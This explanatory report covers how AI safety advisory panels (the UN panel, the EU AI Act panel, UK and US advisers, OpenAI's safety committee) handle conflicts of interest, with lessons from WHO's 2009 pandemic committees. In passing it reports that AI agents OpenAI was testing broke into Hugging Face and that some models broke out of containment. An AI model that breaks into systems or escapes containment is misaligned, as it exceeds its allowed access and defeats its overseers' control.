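# Managing conflicts of interest on AI safety advisory panels: lessons from pandemic and health expert committees

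## What a conflict of interest is and what AI advisory panels do

An AI safety advisory panel is a group of experts who judge the risks of artificial intelligence for a government, an international organisation or a company. The people who know most about the newest AI systems often work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, or run university laboratories with grants from them. Whoever sets up a panel must decide which of these ties matter and what to do about them. Health agencies have faced the same decision for decades, since the people who know most about a drug or a chemical have often taken money from its maker. The World Health Organization (WHO) had to explain publicly how it had handled such ties after its committee advised on the 2009 influenza pandemic.

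### Why "the money does not affect me" misses the point

An *interest* is any tie that could affect an expert's judgement of the question before the panel, such as a job, shares, research funding, a reputation or a conviction. A *conflict of interest* exists when an interest creates a risk of undue influence on that judgement, whether or not the influence occurs. This definition follows the US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter on medicine. The chapter starts from a primary interest, meaning whatever the expert is there to serve. For a doctor, that is the patient's welfare; for a member of an AI panel, it would be an accurate account of what a model can do and how it might fail. Secondary interests include income, promotion and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they could outweigh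 the primary one.

Experts who are told they have a conflict of interest tend to take it as an accusation. *Protecting the Scientific Integrity of the IARC Monographs*, a set of slides by Vincent Cogliano about his years at the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), quotes some of their replies, including "I didn't disclose it because the money doesn't affect my views." That may be sincere and even true, but telling an expert they have a conflict doesn't imply that the money affected their views. Similarly, a judge can step aside from her brother's trial without admitting that she would have favored him.

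The National Academies argue against trying to settle conflicts of interest by examining an expert's motives, because outsiders can rarely determine them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the advice on its merits works little better. Most people who rely on expert advice cannot check it, and those who can may manage to only after harm has occurred. A minister who reads that a new model poses little risk, for example, cannot rerun the tests. Many such judgements are also close calls, where an honest expert could defend either answer and a slight bias is hardest to detect.

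Experts are also poorly placed to see their own bias. Sah (2024), in *Deep Professionalism*, reviews research on doctors and managers, including a study of 400 managers in which those with an inflated sense of their own professionalism were more willing to accept conflicts because they trusted themselves to resist. Sah also reports that such people can neither predict their bias beforehand nor recognise it afterwards. In a survey of 188 journal reviewers, *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 67% of those without industry ties thought that a fee of any size from a drug company would probably bias an author, compared with 33% of those with ties. The survey cannot show which group was right, and people who think fees are harmless may simply be more likely to accept them. Still, organisers who let members with ties decide whether ties matter should expect them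 to be lenient. None of this research is about AI advisers, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to medicine.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess them by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the expert's freedom to decide. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether someone independent reviews it. A single lecture fee from an AI developer, paid to someone who comments on one chapter, rates low on nearly all of these factors, while shares in a young AI company, held by the person who drafts the finding on its model, rate high.

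Definitions of a conflict of interest differ in how they treat perceived conflicts. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which recruited the EU's AI experts, counts any interest that may compromise an expert's independence or that others may *reasonably* perceive as doing so. The National Academies object to separating "actual" from "perceived" conflicts. They argue that outsiders cannot know what an expert is thinking, so every conflict is judged by appearances, and that a separate category for perceived conflicts allows accusations based on uninformed suspicion. The word "reasonably" removes most of the difference between the two positions, provided the organiser writes down in advance which circumstances qualify.

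Many health bodies do not define a conflict of interest in their policies. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found a definition in only 19 of the 54 manuals for writing medical guidelines that dealt with the disclosure of interests. *Disclosure, transparency, and accountability*, a survey of public drug committees in the WHO's South-East Asia Region, found one in 6 of 45 policies.

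### Money, employers and convictions

A *personal financial interest* is money that an expert receives or could receive. For example, a panel member has one if they own shares in a company while the panel decides whether to class that company's model as dangerous.

An *institutional interest* is money or benefit that goes to the expert's employer or research unit. Take a professor who accepts no fees from anyone but whose laboratory runs its experiments on computing time donated by an AI developer. The National Academies generally worry less about payments of this kind, at least where a university oversees them, than about consulting income. They also say that the size of an interest should be measured against the budget it supports, and by that test the donated computing could matter a great deal: the professor can live without a fee, while the laboratory may have no research without the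 machines. (Some writers use "institutional conflict" differently, for an organisation whose own aims are at risk because of another body's money. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, on lessons from tobacco, does so. That raises the separate matter of who funds the panel itself.)

An *intellectual interest* is a stake in a conclusion that comes from published work, public positions or a career. In July 2026, for example, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel's first report put the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk at the front and covered the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly. They wrote that these priorities mirror the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They said they did not doubt those members'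 integrity, but objected that nobody had explained how the panel chose its topics. The article discloses that Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. A panellist who has spent ten years arguing that AI risk is overblown would also have an intellectual interest.

Experts disagree about whether this third kind can be a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that it cannot. They reason that a scientist cannot give up her training the way she can sell shares. A sponsor's money also biases results in the sponsor's favour, while a scientist who wants recognition may find it on either side of a debate. That money can distort a whole literature, while one person's convictions affect only the work that person is involved in. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of US drug advisory committees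 in which every recusal on "intellectual" grounds led to a decision that favoured industry.

Their claim about direction looks weakest for AI. The influence of convictions may be unpredictable across a whole profession, but anyone can guess which way a particular expert leans if she has signed open letters on the subject. That alone is no reason to remove her, because a panel of people who had never published a view on AI risk would consist of people who had not studied it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which governs study panels drawn from the world's science academies, takes a middle position. Panel members sign a statement about conflicts that leaves out bias, which the Partnership considers too subjective for it to judge, but the Partnership does ask the nominating academies whether a candidate's past positions cast doubt on her ability to respect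 other views. It seems sensible to have experts declare intellectual interests on the form, and for the organiser to manage those interests mainly through the mix of people on the panel.

### Telling the organiser and telling the public

A *declaration* is what an expert tells the panel's organiser about their interests. *Disclosure* means making those interests public. Official documents often use "disclose" for both, so it is worth checking who receives the information. The UN's *FAQ* on its AI panel states that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues found no individual member's declaration in the July report or the documents around it. Interests may also be shared with the rest of the panel. Under its code of conduct, IARC (2026) has experts fill in a form and also tell their fellow members aloud at the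 start, unless the chair or the secretariat does it for them.

A declaration covers a *look-back period*, the number of past years for which the expert must list ties. The European Commission asks for five years of jobs, consultancies and research support; Cogliano's slides give four years for IARC. A *cooling-off period* is a time before or after service when the rules forbid certain ties. The Commission's call bars people who work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, when they apply or while they serve, but it sets no cooling-off period before service. Someone who had left a developer a month earlier could therefore apply, but had to declare the job, and officials could still judge it a conflict.

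Declaring an interest is also different from having a conflict. The Commission tells applicants that a "yes" on the form does not disqualify them, and its officials decide whether the interest matters for the work at hand.

### The panels and what their advice can set off

International scientific panels assess evidence for many governments at once. The main one for AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It writes an annual report for a UN forum of governments and can issue shorter briefs when it sees fit. It does not set or enforce rules, but it can draw attention to a problem. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief that the panel published in September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. In it, the panel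 examined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and concluded that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. A panel that judges an incident at a named company needs to know which of its members have ties to that company or its rivals.

Government panels range from groups whose advice a minister may ignore to groups with a formal role in enforcement, such as the EU's AI Act Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under *Article 90* of the EU's AI law (European Commission), the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Stan (2026)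 reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 these powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it can start the process, so a conflict of interest on this panel is serious on the National Academies' scale.

Companies also set up their own committees, usually of outside experts who advise the executives or the board. The company decides what powers a committee has, which might include delaying a release or might extend only to writing a memo. It also picks the members, generally pays them, and controls what they see. Every paid member therefore has a financial tie to the company under review, whoever the company picks. Outsiders can usefully ask how much the members depend on the fee, whether the company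 can dismiss them, and whether they may publish. A contract with an AI provider would also rule members out of the EU panel.

### From ignoring conflicts to avoiding them

Cogliano sets out six approaches, which run roughly from lax to strict. The AI illustrations here are added to his list.

| Approach | What it would look like on an AI panel |
|---|---|
| Ignore the issue | The organiser never asks about ties. Cogliano notes that fewer organisations now do this. |
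| Disclosure only | The report lists members' ties to AI companies, and everyone drafts and votes. |
| Disclosure, with a limit on numbers | The same, except that the organiser checks that not too many members have conflicts. |
| Balance with unconflicted experts | A developer's consultant sits among academics with no ties to any developer. |
| Balance with opposed interests | The consultant sits across from someone whose funder wants strict limits on AI. |
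| Strive to avoid conflicts | The organiser looks for a comparable expert without the tie. |

Disclosure alone leaves readers to discount the advice by some unknown amount. Balancing opposed interests assumes that they cancel out. Another reply that Cogliano collected was "Just get all the experts together and let them fight it out." This has a particular weakness for AI, because advisers to two rival developers may disagree about whose model is riskier but agree that regulators should leave both alone. In practice, organisers mix the approaches. In Bero and Grundy's model for a grant panel, the chair has no financial conflicts, fewer than half of the members have any, and those members leave the room for applications that affect their interests.

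*Recusal* means stepping out of a particular discussion or vote while staying on the panel. *Exclusion* means refusing someone a seat because of an interest. The Commission's rules allow both, and also let it keep a member from helping to draft an opinion.

Recusal is meant to protect the panel from a company's influence, but it could also make it harder to issue a qualified alert about that company. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the EU's implementing rules. If that means a majority of all sixty members, not just those voting, an alert takes 31 votes and a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. The panel can adopt more specific procedures, and how to count recusals would be a good subject for one.

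A *waiver* is a written exception that lets a person with a disqualifying interest take part and gives the reasons for it. The National Academies say someone with a conflict may participate when the expected benefit exceeds the risk and safeguards have reduced that risk. Their example is a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and helps to design its first trial because nobody else knows how to administer the product safely. They want such cases to be exceptional.

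Panels can avoid the need for an exception by giving people limited roles. IARC created the role of *invited specialist* for someone with a conflict who informs the panel but does not draft its interpretation or join its conclusions. An *observer*, often sent by a company or campaign, may watch a meeting but takes no part in the evaluation. IARC requires observers to declare their interests as well.

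### The best-qualified panel and the impartial one

Cogliano sees two competing ideals behind all these devices: an evaluation by the most-qualified experts, and an evaluation "whose impartiality is beyond question". The public may stop trusting the result if the organiser seats experts with conflicts, but the result may look scientifically weak if prominent experts are left out. Strictly excluding experts with conflicts is therefore not automatically the safe choice.

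The InterAcademy Partnership tends to favour competence over avoiding apparent conflicts. It observes that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may bring a panel insights it needs. It therefore decides case by case and relies heavily on the nominating academy, which knows the candidate best but is also likely to be made up of the candidate's colleagues.

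The European Commission, by contrast, filled sixty seats on its AI panel without current company staff, mostly with academics, so a large panel of this kind is feasible. It is harder to tell whether the panel knows enough about unreleased models, but the AI Act gives it another way to learn about them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, which explains the purpose of the alerts, the panel should be able to ask the Commission to demand documents and information from a provider. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has already contributed questions to formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. A panel that can get information this way has less need for members who already have it. The UN panel has no comparable power, and Tucker and colleagues point out that its first report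 relied heavily on evidence from developers.

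## How AI advisory panels handle industry ties today

### The UN panel's rules

According to the UN's FAQ, the open call for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. That is about 65 for each of the 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The list also had to balance regions, disciplines and the sexes, which narrowed the choice for any one seat. Even so, the UN could probably have filled the panel without anyone on an AI company's payroll. Its rules did not require this, and it appointed at least one person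 who was on one.

Those rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel. Candidates must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when nominated, and members must continue to do so after appointment. These declarations go to the UN, and the resolution does not require anyone to make them public.

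The UN resolution also calls for candidates to disclose their *conflicts*, whereas the European Commission asks for a list of ties, so UN candidates must first decide for themselves which ties count as conflicts. A candidate who believes that a consulting fee has no effect on her views could leave it out in good faith, unless the form requires more. The resolution doesn't set a look-back period, name anyone to review the answers, or mention recusal.

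Negotiators tightened the text over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), one of the drafts, only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. A later draft made disclosure compulsory but limited only the number of members who could share a nationality. The final resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and bars UN employees.

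That limit stops one company from packing the panel, but it would allow forty companies to hold a seat each. Researchers at Oxford have proposed capping the total number of industry experts, which would prevent this.

### What the UN publishes about members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives the public a biography of a few lines for each member. Five biographies list a current post at a large company: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Several others mention smaller firms that the member founded or runs, such as Multiverse Computing in Spain.

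The panel members' biographies let readers see, for example, that one member is a research director at Meta, and take that into account. But the page doesn't list shares, consulting work or research grants, which are the ties that would matter for the university academics who make up most of the panel. Readers can't tell whether an AI developer funds a professor's laboratory, so they may find it easier to allow for the ties of members who openly work in industry.

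The first dispute over a particular member concerned ties to both a government and a company. Ukraine abstained from the appointment vote, and its representative said that the expert Russia had nominated kept close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". He said this raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The panel's one Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is managing director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, according to his UN biography, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. UNRIC's account records no reply from him or from Russia. Sberbank also develops AI, and its GigaChat model appears among the references in the panel's first report. Neznamov therefore also has an ordinary commercial interest, regardless of the political objection.

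### A panel that must write its own procedures

The resolution does not explain how the panel should work or who should decide. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says the text is vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, where a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including the policy on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and administer its rules.

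This arrangement keeps governments at a distance, as many of them wanted, especially in rich countries. It also means that panel members set the conflict-of-interest rules that will apply to them. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result. In June, Oweke said the panel still had to build its working methods from scratch. He also questioned whether it could stay independent of big technology companies when four of its forty members worked mainly for American ones.

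The co-chairs described how the panel works when they briefed the General Assembly that month. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, Yoshua Bengio explained that members ranked and chose among seven working groups based on where they felt best placed to contribute. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller group of volunteers, with at least one from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions, and all members could attend its meetings too.

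Such openness makes it harder for one person to slant a chapter unnoticed, but it also makes recusal difficult. On a committee that votes, a member can leave the room for one item. The UN panel builds consensus over months of drafts, and held more than sixty online meetings before its first report. A member with a stake in the findings on, say, the reliability of a company's models would have to stay out of that passage from the first outline to the last edit, including when the editorial group handled it. Members also chose their own groups by expertise, and experts are likely to have ties in their own field.

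The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that convening forty experts had not removed the pressure from governments and from a field that industry largely funds. "We felt it," she said. She added that the panel had resisted the pressure, though outsiders can't check this.

The UN may also be managing conflicts privately. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on overlapping appointments in AI governance, Kahl (2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed mitigations, including recusal, where necessary. He presents the UN panel as an example of good practice. If his account is right, the UN does more than its resolution requires, but the members' page doesn't show who has such an arrangement or what it covers.

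### Who pays for the UN panel

The resolution gave the panel no dedicated funding. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public, from states, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector. It would not stop an AI developer from contributing openly to the panel that assesses its models.

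When the UN proposed the panel's members, a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation that expected to run out of cash by July would support it (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Guterres was confident that money would be found because of the global interest in the panel. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain for financial and in-kind contributions, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry. At the June briefing, Bengio asked states to keep paying for in-person meetings.

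Omidyar Network owns shares in Anthropic, one of the companies under assessment. *The Guardian*, which ran a series with the network's funding, told readers that the network had announced in 2024 that it had bought the shares. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, quoted that note and complained that the newspaper had added it late and left out the size of the holding. Although a funder's shares are not an interest of any panel member, they are a reason to ask how much the funder gives, what the money is for, and whether it can stop giving. The UN's report does not include any of this information.

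### The July critique and its five proposals

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued that the panel had not shown how its independence from industry and states is secured. Their complaint about priorities, covered in the previous section, was part of this argument. They pointed out that the report names donors but does not give the amounts, the split between cash and in-kind help, or any conditions, but they said that this "is not evidence of capture".

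The report's own passage on independence relies on a different protection. Members serve in a personal capacity and, as UN "experts on mission", have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Guterres went further when he welcomed them, saying that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to a United Nations press release. But the promise covers instructions, and most conflicts of interest don't involve any. An expert who owns shares in a developer has an interest even if the company never contacts them.

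Tucker and colleagues made five proposals:

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel selects priorities, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.
2. Publish the process: meeting summaries, submitted evidence and the responses to expert comments.
3. Present competing positions where members disagree, with an indication of how strong the evidence is for each.
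4. Publish every member's declaration and every donor's amounts and conditions, create a permanent committee to handle conflicts and recusals, and keep the writing teams balanced.
5. Pay for the panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

The fourth recommendation would do the most to address industry ties, and it would take little extra work because the UN already collects the declarations. Tucker and colleagues assign it, along with the fifth, to member states and the UN Secretariat, but Oweke's account of the panel's powers suggests that the panel could act without them. If the co-chairs and vice-chairs write the rules of procedure, they can include a recusal rule. Individual members could also publish their own declarations now, though they would give up some privacy.

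Part of the fifth already exists in a weak form. The UN's FAQ states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. According to a note in the July report, drafting support staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Still, the UN's digital office now coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke recalls that governments had been unwilling to give it to that office.

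The critics also disclosed ties of their own. Their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published their article, noted beneath it that Omidyar Network had funded the outlet. Omidyar therefore funded both the panel and the outlet that published the complaint about the panel's funders. Both ties were disclosed in writing, so readers could find them easily.

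The issue came up again on 25 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and the headline names OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UN's acknowledgement that conflicts exist does not necessarily mean it accepted that they had changed the panel's work. But the timing was poor. The panel had just published its brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the acknowledgement followed a newspaper investigation. Disclosing the same facts on the members' page in February would have done more for trust.

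### The International AI Safety Report and its chair's other roles

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, and appointed Bengio to chair it. According to Kahl, the chair had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. The report also had an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. The government published the panel members' names and posts by country, about as much detail as the UN provides.

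This dispute is about Bengio's several jobs. Kahl gives a second-hand account of two answers by ministers in the House of Lords, and he says he is raising questions for institutions, not making allegations against Bengio. The first answer concerned funding for the report. In April 2025 the government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Mila's unique relationship with Bengio as chair. The chair needed researchers and writers who answered to him, and Mila could employ them.

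That is an institutional interest, not a personal one, and the reason for it is plausible. British procurement law also required officials to assess conflicts before awarding the contract, and they did. A member of the Lords then asked whether the government would publish the assessment, or at least a summary. The minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment had taken place. The public therefore does not know what the assessment covered. Officials may have looked only at the contract, or they may also have considered whether a chair whose institute depends on the report for income is less free to criticise the government that commissions it.

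The second answer concerned the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme of the UK's AI Security Institute that funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Bengio joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the programme had funded sixty projects, including one he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The minister said the grant to LawZero was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, covering staff and overheads, and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

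Keeping advisers out of grant selection is a better safeguard than asking them to step out when their own application comes up, because colleagues on a board may hesitate to mark each other down. But it does not cover the earlier decision about which research the programme will favour, and the government described the board's job as guiding the programme's direction and research focus. Kahl notes that the first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, so the advisers could have shaped that call only if someone consulted them beforehand. The question in the Lords had also asked what interests the advisers declared and what recusal arrangements applied. According to Kahl, the answer addressed neither.

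Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras likewise serves on both the UN panel and the Safety Report's advisory panel. Some overlap is to be expected when several governments seek the same expertise at once. But Kahl argues that each institution examines only its own decision and may assume that another has looked at how the roles interact. His modest remedy seems right. He wants each organiser to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving out, and he doesn't want a global supervisor of appointments.

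Overlapping membership is another problem, and a conflict-of-interest form won't reveal it. If the same few people write the UN's assessment, advise the EU on enforcement and chair the report that both draw on, agreement among the three documents may be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions.

### The EU panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the Commission's AI Office must set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts. In its call for experts, the Commission applied the independence requirement by barring providers' staff and contractors, as the previous section described.

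Under the EU rule, the five UN members with posts at large companies would probably all have been ineligible. The EU has good reason to be stricter, because its panel can trigger an investigation of a named company and the UN's cannot. The rule still leaves much to officials' judgement, such as whether research support from a developer matters. A grant from a foundation that holds shares in a developer is even further from what the rule prohibits, although the Commission could treat it as a perceived conflict.

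The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights organisation, has objected to "managing" conflicts on this panel. The objection has some merit, because an office required to manage conflicts will expect to have some and may come to treat a recorded recusal as enough. European courts have also overturned a decision on a medicine because an adviser appeared partial, so an EU panel runs a legal risk that the UN panel does not.

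Preventing every conflict would mean excluding every academic with a developer's grant or a past consultancy, in a field that industry funds heavily. For employees and contractors, the Commission has in effect accepted the case for prevention. For weaker ties, "managing" conflicts is hard to avoid, so it matters whether the public can see what the Commission did about them. The public declarations help, but they don't show which interests led to a recusal.

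### Individual advisers in Britain and the United States

Governments also take advice on AI from individuals, who often come from the investment side of the industry. Other members of a panel can balance one member's industry ties, but nobody does this for a sole adviser or a chair.

In 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in many AI start-ups, to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. It published the mitigations he agreed to, so outsiders could judge whether they were enough. The main one was selling his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models. Unlike recusal, selling removes the conflicting interest. Recusal would also be impractical for the chair, because the job centres on leading developers.

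Conflicts of interest can also arise when an adviser moves towards industry, as in a later British case. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. In a letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to his taking what it called a global lobbying role with Anthropic while he stayed on as chair. Because much of ARIA's research involves AI, the committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place. The committee's judgement does not suggest that Clifford had misused either position.

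The United States relies on waivers. Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in a government matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers "special government employees", part-time advisers who may serve up to 130 days a year and can usually keep their outside jobs. An appointing official can waive the ban in writing after deciding that the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their service.

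In 2025 the White House granted conflict-of-interest waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The first, in March, covered digital assets, and another covered AI. According to the first, Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of digital assets. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he had kept hundreds of investments with links to AI and that policies he supported could benefit them. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees.

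Publishing the waivers was useful because it let the press test them. Much of the argument was over what counts as an AI investment, now that almost every software company describes itself as an AI company. A waiver based on the size of a holding can't settle that question, so it has to list which holdings it covers and why. An AI panel that grants exceptions would have to do the same.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

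OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. In September 2024 the company announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI briefed the committee on the safety evaluations of major models and gave it, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

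Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict, a chief executive judging his own launches. The committee can also hold back a product, which is more power than any of the public panels has. But "independent" means something different here than in the EU's law, and a seat on a developer's board would rule a candidate out of the EU panel. All four members were directors of OpenAI, with a director's duties to the company. D'Angelo's company also sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors through an app called Poe. These ties don't imply that the members are lenient, and a director with a reputation to protect may be stricter than an outsider.

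The committee can still be useful to the public, but its approval of a model is best read as an internal company control, like an audit committee's sign-off. A government panel shouldn't treat it as a second independent opinion.

### The arrangements side by side

| Body | Declaration | Disclosure | Recusal | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Conflicts, at nomination and throughout service | Short biographies; donors' names without amounts | Nothing in the resolution; Kahl reports case-by-case agreements | UN employees; any third member with the same nationality or affiliation |
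| International AI Safety Report and the Alignment Project (UK) | Officials assessed conflicts for the Mila contract; on Kahl's account, the minister did not say what the Alignment Project's advisers declared | Names and posts of the report's advisory panel; the Mila assessment is unpublished | The minister did not say | Alignment Project advisers take no part in choosing grants |
| EU scientific panel | Five years of jobs, consultancies and research support | The law requires public declarations | The Commission can require it | Anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one |
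| Chair of the UK taskforce (Hogarth) | To the government before he took up the post | The government published the mitigations | Of limited use to a chair | The chair sold holdings instead |
| US part-time advisers | To government ethics officials | The White House published Sacks's waivers | Required by law where their own finances are at stake, unless waived | Not automatic; many keep outside jobs and holdings |
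| OpenAI's committee | An internal matter for the company | Members' names | An internal matter for the company | The chief executive left in 2024; all members were company directors |

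## What pandemic committees got wrong in 2009 and 2020

The September 2026 dispute over the UN panel's donors had a precedent elsewhere in the UN system. In 2009, WHO took advice on an influenza pandemic from a committee that included several experts with ties to drug companies. WHO did not publish the experts' names or ties for more than a year, and it spent much of 2010 answering journalists and parliamentarians who suspected serious wrongdoing. A review committee later read WHO's internal papers and questioned the people involved, and the most serious accusation did not hold up. The affair still damaged WHO's reputation.

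### The annexes of 2004

In October 2002, WHO brought influenza experts to Geneva to work out how governments should use vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Representatives of two manufacturers, Roche and Aventis Pasteur, also attended. The guidelines, published in 2004, stated that countries considering antivirals would need to stockpile them in advance because supplies were very limited. Two new antivirals had reached the market in 1999: Roche's oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and zanamivir (Relenza), from the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

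Three experts wrote annexes to the WHO guidance under their own names. Six years later the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, looked into what drug companies had paid them. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antivirals, confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy when WHO produced and published the guidance. Arnold Monto, who wrote about vaccines, had declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK in journal articles of the period. Karl Nicholson, who wrote a general annex on pandemic influenza, had declared travel money and fees from both companies, but said that his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001.

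None of the three seems to have hidden anything. They told the journalists that WHO asks experts at its meetings for declarations of interest, and WHO later confirmed that everyone at the 2002 meeting had submitted a form and that it had reviewed them all. But it had not published a summary with the guidelines. "WHO regrets this oversight," it said in a statement quoted in CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010). The office of WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, refused Cohen and Carter's request for the forms.

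Conflict-of-interest declarations in journals were a poor substitute for disclosure by WHO. Steven Miles, a bioethicist quoted in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), pointed out that health officials in countries like Thailand or Nepal relied on WHO's guidelines but might have no access to the journals that carried the declarations.

Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, defended WHO. He said he couldn't think of anyone in the world who knew more about antivirals than Hayden. He also told Declan Butler, for the *Nature* article *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, that it was naive to think three scientists could control the recommendations of an international panel of 22. He was probably right about the panel. But signing the annex on a class of drugs gives an expert more say than one seat among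 22, and WHO's own 2003 rules recommended that people with a conflict stay out of the affected part of the work. Hayden could have told the panel everything he knew while someone without a Roche contract wrote the annex.

### Fifteen members and an adviser

On 25 April 2009, after Mexico and the United States reported outbreaks of a new H1N1 virus ("swine flu"), WHO Director-General Margaret Chan convened an Emergency Committee. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on cross-border health threats, require the Director-General to consult such a committee before declaring an international emergency. The committee's fifteen members and one adviser met by telephone. They advised on whether the outbreak was an emergency, what countries should do about travel and surveillance, and when to raise the pandemic alert level. Chan declared the highest level, Phase 6 (a full pandemic), on 11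 June.

WHO publicly named only the chair of its Emergency Committee, John Mackenzie of Curtin University in Australia. It normally names the members of an expert committee once the committee has finished its work, often the same day. The Emergency Committee sat until August 2010, so a practice designed for one-day consultations kept the other members' names secret for over fifteen months.

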